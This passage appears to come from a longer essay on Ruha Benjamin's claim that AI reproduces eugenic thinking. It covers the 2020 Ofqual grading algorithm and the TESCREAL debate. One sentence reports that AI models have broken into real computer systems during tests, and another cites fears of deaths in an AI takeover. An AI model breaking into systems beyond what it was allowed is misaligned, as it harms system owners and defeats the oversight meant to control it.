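One of Benjamin's favourite examples is the grading of British school-leavers in 2020, when the pandemic stopped them from sitting their A-levels, the exams that decide university places. Teachers in England submitted a predicted grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. The regulator, Ofqual, then used each school's results from the previous three years and the pupils' earlier exam results to estimate how many of each grade the school should get, and assigned the grades in rank order. Ofqual's algorithm was a set of statistical rules that people had written, though The Rocky Mountain Collegian calls it AI in its report on a lecture Benjamin gave in Colorado in September 2025.

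It lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades and raised only about 2%, according to Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020). Most of the lowered grades fell by one grade. Schools Week (2020) reports that 3.5% of all grades fell by two or more.

Private schools gained the most. The proportion of their grades at A or A*, the top two, rose 4.7 percentage points, from 43.9% in 2019 to 48.6%, Tes (2020) reported. Comprehensives, which take pupils of all abilities, gained 2 points and selective grammar schools 1.2. Sixth-form and further education colleges gained just 0.3, according to Carr (2020). Class size was part of the reason, since private schools have many small classes and colleges have few. The method was unreliable for small groups, so Ofqual kept teachers' more generous grades in the smallest classes and gave them some weight in classes of up to about 15.

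The pattern by family background is less simple. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) divides pupils into three groups by the deprivation of the area where they live. For the poorest and richest groups, the percentages of entries at or above a given grade were:

| Pupils and grade | 2019 | Teachers, 2020 | Algorithm, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest third, A or above | 20.0 | 31.4 | 21.0 |
| Richest third, A or above | 27.6 | 39.7 | 28.3 |
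| Poorest third, C or above | 72.6 | 85.0 | 74.6 |
| Richest third, C or above | 80.3 | 89.3 | 81.0 |

The poorest pupils gained slightly more than the richest compared with 2019, but they lost out at grade C compared with their teachers' grades. The teachers' grades would have cut the gap between the groups from 7.7 points to 4.3, while the algorithm cut it only to 6.4. Some of that difference may have come from generous grading, since Ofqual cites research that teachers overestimate disadvantaged pupils' grades more.

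Benjamin is right that Ofqual's algorithm was "reflecting and reproducing" old inequalities. It made few of them worse overall, but it was very unfair to individuals. A brilliant pupil at a school with no recent A* grades had little chance of getting one, however well she might have done in the exam. This could happen without anyone at Ofqual disliking poor children, which supports Benjamin's view that a system can be biased even if its designers aren't.

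For the same reason, the case can't show a eugenic motive. The historian Nazlin Bhimani, writing for the Wellcome Collection, connects the 2020 grades with the history of eugenics in British education through the habit of labelling and ranking children. But the algorithm contained no theory of inborn ability. It graded pupils partly on their school's record, whereas Pearson thought schools made little difference. Ofqual wanted to prevent grade inflation, and openDemocracy's *The problem isn’t the algorithm. It’s the class system* blames the decision to protect the "integrity of the qualification". Someone who believed that talent was spread evenly across social classes could have made the same decision.

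After days of protest the government gave in. Pupils received their teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records.

Benjamin also gave Hendrix an example of designers getting it right. Researchers building a tool to predict patients' pain realised that doctors often underrate the pain of Black patients, so they trained the tool on what patients themselves reported. Its predictions became more accurate and less biased. In this case, quantifying people was compatible with treating them fairly because the researchers chose the right thing to measure.

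### Bunkers, frozen bodies and network states

Benjamin's third claim is that technology leaders' private plans reveal who they expect the future to be for. Harvard Gazette's *Future doesn’t have to be dystopian, says Ruha Benjamin* quotes her on billionaires who build bunkers to survive an AI apocalypse and try to cheat death through cryopreservation, which means freezing the dead in the hope that medicine will one day revive them. She says they also scout for places to put "network states", online communities that acquire land and seek recognition as countries. She hears a "eugenic calculus" in these leaders' rhetoric, in which the weak must be sacrificed so that the strong survive.

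She traces her interest in such divisions to the Marshall Islands, where her family moved when she was 15. They lived among the American military community on Kwajalein, with its golf courses and perfect lawns, while Marshallese people lived on crowded Ebeye nearby. She told the Singapore audience that these "aren’t parallel universes" and that one "requires the other."

Building a bunker is weak evidence of eugenics. It may be selfish to save only yourself, but a eugenicist thinks that the people left outside ought not to be saved. Bunkers also fit poorly with the argument that hype and doom are a sales pitch, because a person who spends his own money on one probably believes the warnings. He could also profit from them, but then they are more than a sales pitch. Network states come closer to Benjamin's charge, because their founders can choose who gets in and leave everyone else's problems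 behind, although admitting people for their money or opinions is different from admitting them for their genes.

Unlike a private bunker, AI safety research is meant to protect even people who could never afford a shelter. Christiano fears that many people would die during or after an AI takeover if humans couldn't keep the environment habitable.

Memphis is a better example for Benjamin than the bunkers. Speaking in Colorado, she described Colossus, a 750,000-square-foot supercomputer that Elon Musk was building in Memphis. She said that its use of natural gas added to air pollution in neighbourhoods that had already suffered decades of environmental harm. The people who breathe the fumes are harmed for the sake of someone else's future, while a bunker's neighbours are not. This is a familiar kind of environmental injustice, and it is just as wrong whether or not anyone calls it eugenic.

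### Ustopia

Benjamin's alternative to the two stories is "ustopia". Margaret Atwood coined the word from utopia and dystopia because she thought each contains a hidden version of the other. In her TED talk *Is Technology Our Savior — or Our Slayer?*, Benjamin stresses the "us" in the word, saying that the future is us and will be as loathsome or loving as we are. A ustopia still has tensions, but everyone in it has what they need to thrive.

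Her main example is Decidim ("we decide" in Catalan), open-source software that Barcelona uses alongside neighbourhood meetings to make policy. More than 40,000 residents have submitted proposals, she says, and about 70% of the city government's action plan came directly from them. More than 80 other cities have adapted it. This is much better than inviting people to give advice and then ignoring it, as Sidewalk Labs did in Toronto. Still, 40,000 is about one in forty of Barcelona's residents, and those with time to write proposals may not be typical. It is also not obvious how to extend the method from traffic and housing to an AI system that affects people in every country.

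In 2026 Benjamin also proposed two other meanings for the initials AI, "ancestral intelligence" and "abundant imagination". The first appears to mean learning from traditions that technologists overlook, especially those of Black thinkers from W. E. B. Du Bois to the novelist Octavia Butler. She had told Hesselbein that we need to recover kinds of imagination that people have buried or dismissed as "backwards and primitive". "Abundant imagination" means refusing "false notions of hierarchy and scarcity", and she wants schools to encourage it.

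In Colorado she supported her argument about schools with a study by George Land, in which 98% of young children but only 2% of adults scored at "genius level" for divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many ideas. This is an odd choice for a critic of quantified intelligence, because the result comes from a creativity test with a cut-off for genius. The children and adults were also different people, so their scores could differ for many reasons besides schooling.

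The most practical part of her programme is local resistance to data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. She told Hendrix that she had met organisers from Virginia at a gathering called Take Back Tech, and that they were fighting data centres. Later, in the Parker Lecture, she cited research finding that opponents had blocked or delayed two out of three of the projects they targeted. These campaigns give residents a say that no company offered them, and may also appeal to people who want AI to slow down for other reasons. But a delayed data centre may still open, and a developer who meets resistance in one town can look for another where people are less organised.

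## The TESCREAL paper by Gebru and Torres, and the replies to it

In April 2024, two months after *Imagination* appeared, the journal *First Monday* published *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the best-known attempt to connect AI with eugenics. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who says Google fired her over her concerns about language models, wrote it with Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the longtermist movement before turning against it. They ask why anyone is trying to build AGI. In a summary with the same title, DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, says they trace the goal to "the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". Gebru and Torres try to document this historical connection with names, dates and sums of money, while Benjamin mostly looks for a shared way of thinking.

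### The seven letters

Torres coined the acronym to save space. In a 2023 conversation, Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres gave Bostrom as the typical case. He is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, helped to found longtermism and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Explaining all this for each person made the draft unmanageable. The letters stand for:

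- **Transhumanism**, which Torres considers the backbone of the bundle.
- **Extropianism**, the first organised transhumanist movement. Its libertarian founders set up the Extropy Institute in 1988 and hoped that intelligence, order and vitality would grow without limit.
- **Singularitarianism**, the expectation that AI will improve itself until it far surpasses us.
- **Cosmism**, in the modern form promoted by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who imagines future minds spreading through space and re-engineering the universe.
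- **Rationalism**, here meaning the community around Yudkowsky's blog LessWrong, whose members try to reason with less bias.
- **Effective altruism**.
- **Longtermism**, which Torres thinks combines the other six into a single picture of what the future should be.

Ozy Brennan points out in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply in the magazine *Asterisk*, that cosmism and extropianism are nearly synonyms.

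### From Galton to the Extropians

Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. The first, which began with Galton and declined in the 1970s, relied on breeding over many generations. The second emerged in the 1990s, after genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation. Torres says its defenders call it "liberal eugenics" to distinguish it from the authoritarian kind.

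Julian Huxley connects eugenics and transhumanism. In 1957 he used the word "transhumanism" for the belief that the human species can "transcend itself", and by 1959 he was president of the Eugenics Society. In Torres's account, eugenicists who had hoped to perfect the human stock began to think they might go further and create a superior species. Organised transhumanists later combined this ambition with new technology.

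Huxley's career shows that a leading eugenicist found transhumanism congenial, but not that the Extropians took more from him thirty years later than a word and a theme. In a later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, Torres also traces transhumanism to nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism. *Cosmos-politanism*, a history of transhumanist political thought, describes both socialist and liberal versions from the interwar years onwards, including Marxist plans for a world state. These left-wing ancestors make a single line of descent less convincing, but they don't rule out a link to eugenics, since H. G. Wells was both a socialist and a eugenicist.

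Effective altruism's link to eugenics is weaker still. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* objects that the movement goes back to MacAskill and Ord rather than to any eugenicist. Its first large cause was global poverty. Gebru and Torres have to connect it with eugenics mainly through the people it shares with the other six TESCREAL ideologies.

### People and money

Those shared people are easy to find, and so is their money. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a digest of the paper, gives these examples:

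- The investor Peter Thiel gave Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute more than $1.6 million.
- Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, won Thiel's backing at his mansion after the 2010 Singularity Summit.
- Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's largest funder, gave OpenAI $30 million.
- Sam Bankman-Fried's companies supplied $500 million of the $704 million that Anthropic raised within about a year of its founding.

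Some links are looser. For example, Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant under xAI, Elon Musk's company, but the grant went to the Center for AI Safety, a separate organisation whose director advises xAI.

Torres told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the profit motive is at most half of the explanation for AI companies, and that without the TESCREAL ideologies, people would almost certainly not be discussing AGI today. The second claim goes too far, because the computer scientists who launched AI as a field were already proposing machines capable of the most advanced human thought in 1955, decades before the Extropy Institute existed. Ideology also explains who founded the companies better than it explains who funds them now. Microsoft reportedly invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, more than 300 times Open Philanthropy's grant, and Torres accepts that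 such investors expect a profit.

Gebru and Torres also argue that eugenicists' prejudices are still widespread in the TESCREAL bundle. Part of their evidence comes from the Extropians' email list in 1996, where leading figures ranked races by intelligence and some members worried that the press would call them neo-Nazis. Torres adds that several prominent longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*.

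The most telling example is a more recent one from Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, who described an internal scoring system called PELTIV ("potential expected long-term instrumental value"). Candidates with an IQ of 100 lost points, and nobody below 120 could gain any. An employer can prefer clever applicants without thinking that other people's lives matter less, but PELTIV scored people by their expected usefulness to the future, which is close to Beckstead's reason for putting lives in rich countries first.

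### Bostrom's email

Bostrom wrote the most notorious message on the Extropian list in 1996, when he was a student in London. He said he believed that Black people were less intelligent than White people, and he used a racial slur. In January 2023 he heard that someone was searching the archive, so he published the message himself with an apology.

In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom called the email "disgusting" and said it did not represent his views "then or now". He blamed unequal schooling, nutrition and health care for some differences in cognitive ability. He said he had no expertise on whether genes also contribute to differences between groups and would leave that question to others. He also asked himself whether he supported eugenics and answered, "No, not as the term is commonly understood", adding that he favoured wide parental choice in genetic screening, including for some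 enhancements. Some academics thought he was being evasive, according to a news report that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*. Oxford investigated and told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words as "reprehensible" and said that effective altruism rests on the belief that "all people count equally". Some members wanted a stronger reaction from their peers. In the comments on *Do better please* (2023), one wrote that the response on the movement's forum had shaken their confidence more than the collapse of FTX, Bankman-Fried's fraudulent cryptocurrency exchange.

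Another member, Habryka, attacked the *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email* from the opposite side, saying that people do not always count equally in effective altruism. For example, most calculations based on quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which weight each year of life by the person's health, value young people more than old ones. This matters for Benjamin's charge because the same method can count a year of a disabled person's life as less than a full year. Longtermists who reply to her that they count everyone equally need to explain what they are counting.

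Bostrom wrote a racist email in 1996, and in his 2023 apology he rejected its message but left the genetic question open. Neither affects whether preventing extinction is important, since no step in his calculation involves race. His published work is a better place to look for eugenic ideas in the doctrine. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, he listed "dysgenic pressures", the old eugenicist fear that less intelligent people have more children. Very little of his argument depended on this, since he thought evolution was too slow for it to matter before other developments overtook it.

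Gebru and Torres could reply that they are describing a community's culture, and that one email is only part of their evidence. That is reasonable, but a collection of quotations can't show how common an attitude is. To show that, they would need to compare these groups with others, such as academic philosophers or users of other unmoderated mailing lists in the 1990s.

### Why they want narrower machines

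Gebru told the Truthdig audience that the link between eugenics and AGI was more direct than she had expected. Goertzel, who co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007, wanted to create "transhuman AGI", minds that would come after humans. Gebru and Torres argue in their paper that this wish for a superior being has led companies to build systems with no defined purpose.

Engineers test a product by deciding what it is for and checking that it does that safely. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can design suitable tests for a system that is meant to do everything. Their example is Galactica, a model that Meta released in 2022 to summarise papers and solve mathematical problems, among other things. The public demonstration lasted three days because users got the model to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense.

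Gebru and Torres also blame the race for AGI for harming workers and smaller companies. Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters. Lesan AI, which translates Ethiopian languages, lost investors who thought OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although the big companies' models handled those languages badly.

Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems". Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the journal issue, gave Hendrix the example of AI designed only to diagnose disease, which people would have a better chance of understanding and controlling. A 2025 position paper, *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, also argues that the field should give up AGI as its guiding aim, because focusing on it makes it harder for researchers to choose well-motivated goals.

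This argument is the strongest part of the paper, and it doesn't depend on the history of eugenics. The usual reply is that people can test a general system separately for each use, and that general models now do valuable things, such as proving theorems, that nobody built a narrow system to do. But models have broken into real computer systems during tests, which shows how hard it is to foresee everything a general system might do. Yudkowsky, whom the paper treats as a leading TESCREAList, also wants to stop the development of AGI, because he expects it to kill everyone.

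Gebru has kept to this position. She won a Right Livelihood Award, often called the "Alternative Nobel", in 2026. Bergt's German newspaper profile, *Kämpferin für eine bessere Technologie* (2026), reports her view that AI doesn't have to revolve around corporations. On 1 October, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves. She considers claims of existential risk overblown and says that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them.

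A system can be both unreliable and powerful, though, and safety researchers worry about that combination. Her demand that companies answer for harm under existing laws makes sense whether she or the safety researchers are right about extinction.

### Where Benjamin agrees and differs

Torres said on The Nerd Reich's podcast that Benjamin's work had deeply influenced their path as a critic of technology's ideologies. Torres had earlier told the Truthdig audience that one reason for leaving longtermism was reading scholars who weren't white men. Benjamin calls Gebru a colleague and points to her institute. The dates of the book and the paper don't show who influenced whom, because Gebru and Torres were already using the acronym TESCREAL in public in 2023.

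Benjamin, Gebru and Torres all see eugenics behind today's technological utopias and think that hype and doom serve the same people. Gebru calls the promised utopia and apocalypse "two sides of the same coin", which Benjamin turned into a joke about Bitcoin. They also agree about future generations. Torres supports long-term thinking but distinguishes it from longtermism, and Gebru mentions peoples who planned for their descendants by safeguarding nature. Benjamin makes the same point with the principle of seven generations.

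Benjamin relies on different evidence from Gebru and Torres. If Huxley had never joined the Eugenics Society, Gebru and Torres would lose an important link, but Benjamin's argument would hardly change. Her idea of the eugenic imagination is broad enough to include a prison or a park bench. Gebru and Torres concentrate on the people who set AI's goals and fund it, so their claim is narrower and easier to check or refute.

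Their remedies differ too. The paper proposes systems with a narrow purpose, which are easier to test. But Benjamin's own examples include narrow systems that treated people unfairly, such as Beauty AI, which judged selfies, and Ofqual's algorithm, which assigned exam grades. Someone still has to choose a system's purpose and decide what counts as passing, and Benjamin wants the people affected to have that power. Gebru would probably agree, since much of her institute's work concerns exploited workers, but the paper's proposal doesn't guarantee that they would have it.

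### Does the bundle hold together?

Brennan wrote the essay in reply to Torres and never names Benjamin, so readers have to work out which of its arguments apply to her.

Brennan grants that the acronym describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if it is delayed. But they share assumptions that would surprise most people, such as that intelligences descended from us should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about most things but both believe in elections. Brennan thinks it is a mistake to treat the assumptions behind a conversation as the beliefs of everyone who joins it, since an effective altruist, for example, can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

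Torres has answered that an effective altruist who cares only about poverty or animals isn't a TESCREAList, and Gebru and Torres accept in their paper that many people working on AGI don't hold these views. That makes their claim more accurate but less informative, because the label then predicts little about any particular person. The claim also doesn't explain why some people adopt these views later. Gebru says that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was outside the bundle until he talked to the physicist Max Tegmark and became a "full-blown Doomer". She wonders whether scientists like him want to feel important, but he might just have found the argument convincing.

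Benjamin has a similar problem when she treats hype and doom as one sales pitch, since Yudkowsky and Andreessen want opposite policies. That doesn't refute her broader charge, because people can share a habit of ranking lives and still disagree about policy.

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh object to the paper from the left. Both defend transhumanism, and Hughes runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they argue that Gebru and Torres connect people and institutions as a conspiracy theory would and ignore the progressive wing of each philosophy. They also fear that condemning these philosophies wholesale will discourage the left from thinking about the future. They made the same case in Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025).

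Torres told Hendrix that left-wing transhumanists had not contributed significantly to the movement behind the AGI race, but conceded that there may be some truth to the complaint that the left lacks an equally compelling vision. The charge of conspiracy theorizing seems too strong, because grants and shared offices are ordinary evidence of influence. It hardly applies to Benjamin, who thinks bias can work without anyone planning it. Hughes and Sennesh also call for a left-wing vision of the future, which is close to her ustopia.

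### Thought experiments and real priorities

Torres often cites Yudkowsky's question about whether it is worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for an unimaginably large number of people to each get a speck of dust in the eye. Yudkowsky answered that the specks are worse. Brennan replies that analytic ethics, which tests moral principles by close argument, is full of repugnant cases like this. Philosophers use them to find where our principles and intuitions conflict, Brennan says, and then mostly ignore the results.

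Brennan admits that rationalists and effective altruists are different because they act on some of their conclusions. They talk about "getting off the crazy train", or refusing to follow an argument all the way to atrocity, but they struggle to explain why they stop where they do. Torres worries that people pursuing utopia will rule nothing out. Brennan answers that effective altruists universally condemned Bankman-Fried's fraud and that every large movement has its wrongdoers. That is some reassurance about the members, but it may be common sense that restrains them rather than their theory.

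Most of this doesn't address Benjamin's complaint, which is about priorities rather than hypothetical torture, but Brennan's remarks about climate change do. Ord puts the chance that climate change causes human extinction at about one in a thousand. Brennan argues that anyone who accepts this figure and longtermism has a reason to consider banning aeroplanes temporarily. Longtermists don't campaign for that because they think AI is even more dangerous. Their ranking therefore depends on a factual judgement about AI, and doesn't imply that climate change is trivial. But Brennan's argument covers only the harm that warming does by threatening extinction, so the case for protecting a farmer whose crops fail has to come from the rest of the moral theory.

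Brennan also attacks Torres's call to slow or halt technological innovation, pointing out that premature babies and people on ventilators need technology to live. This objection does not apply to Benjamin, who praises software for running a city and a tool for predicting pain.

### Does choice make the difference?

Defenders of transhumanism often reply that transhumanism, unlike eugenics, doesn't coerce people. Virginia sterilised Carrie Buck against her will, while Bostrom wants to leave reproductive decisions to parents. He observes that some bioethicists use "eugenics" so broadly that it covers the genetic screening already available to couples having IVF in Britain and the United States.

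Torres expects a liberal programme to become illiberal in practice. Competition between parents could cause this, for example, even if no law compelled anyone. If most wealthy parents selected embryos for higher predicted intelligence, other parents might feel they had to do the same. Public support for children with disabilities might also shrink because people came to see these children as their parents' mistake. A government could prevent part of this by protecting that support.

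The critics also answer that people can rank lives without force, as the Better Baby contests showed. Torres gives the example of *Should the Baby Live?* (1985), in which Peter Singer and Helga Kuhse defended ending the lives of some severely disabled newborns. They would have given parents a large say, but their argument still depended on judging which lives were likely to go well. Since Singer rejects the longtermist fixation on extinction, the example counts against his ethics more than against longtermism.

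A couple who select an embryo without a gene for a fatal childhood disease are not necessarily ranking people. They may think only about the suffering they can spare a child, and may love a nephew who has the disease. Their choice is also very different from a court-ordered sterilisation. Transhumanists can cite that difference to answer a charge of coercion, but Benjamin's main charge is that people treat some lives as disposable. To answer her, transhumanists have to show that the choices they favour would leave disabled people as secure and respected as everyone else.

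### What an origin can prove

Where an idea came from doesn't settle whether it is true. Epidemiologists with no sympathy for Pearson's eugenics still use his correlation coefficient. *Against TESCREALISM* objects that an argument that could discredit anything proves too much. The risk of an engineered pandemic, if it is real, would be just as real had everyone who first wrote about it been a eugenicist.

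Gebru and Torres can reply that they use history to explain why people want AGI and to warn that old prejudices may have survived, rather than to disprove a formal argument. History is useful for both. Readers can use it to decide what to examine, such as who designed PELTIV and what they were trying to measure. But they then have to check what people now write, fund or build, where an attitude that has survived should be visible.

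Benjamin's argument depends less on intellectual descent, so the objection mostly doesn't apply to it. It does apply to her use of the word "eugenic", which gets much of its force from sterilisation and Nazi Germany. Using it for a video game or a bunker can make them seem more horrifying than they are.
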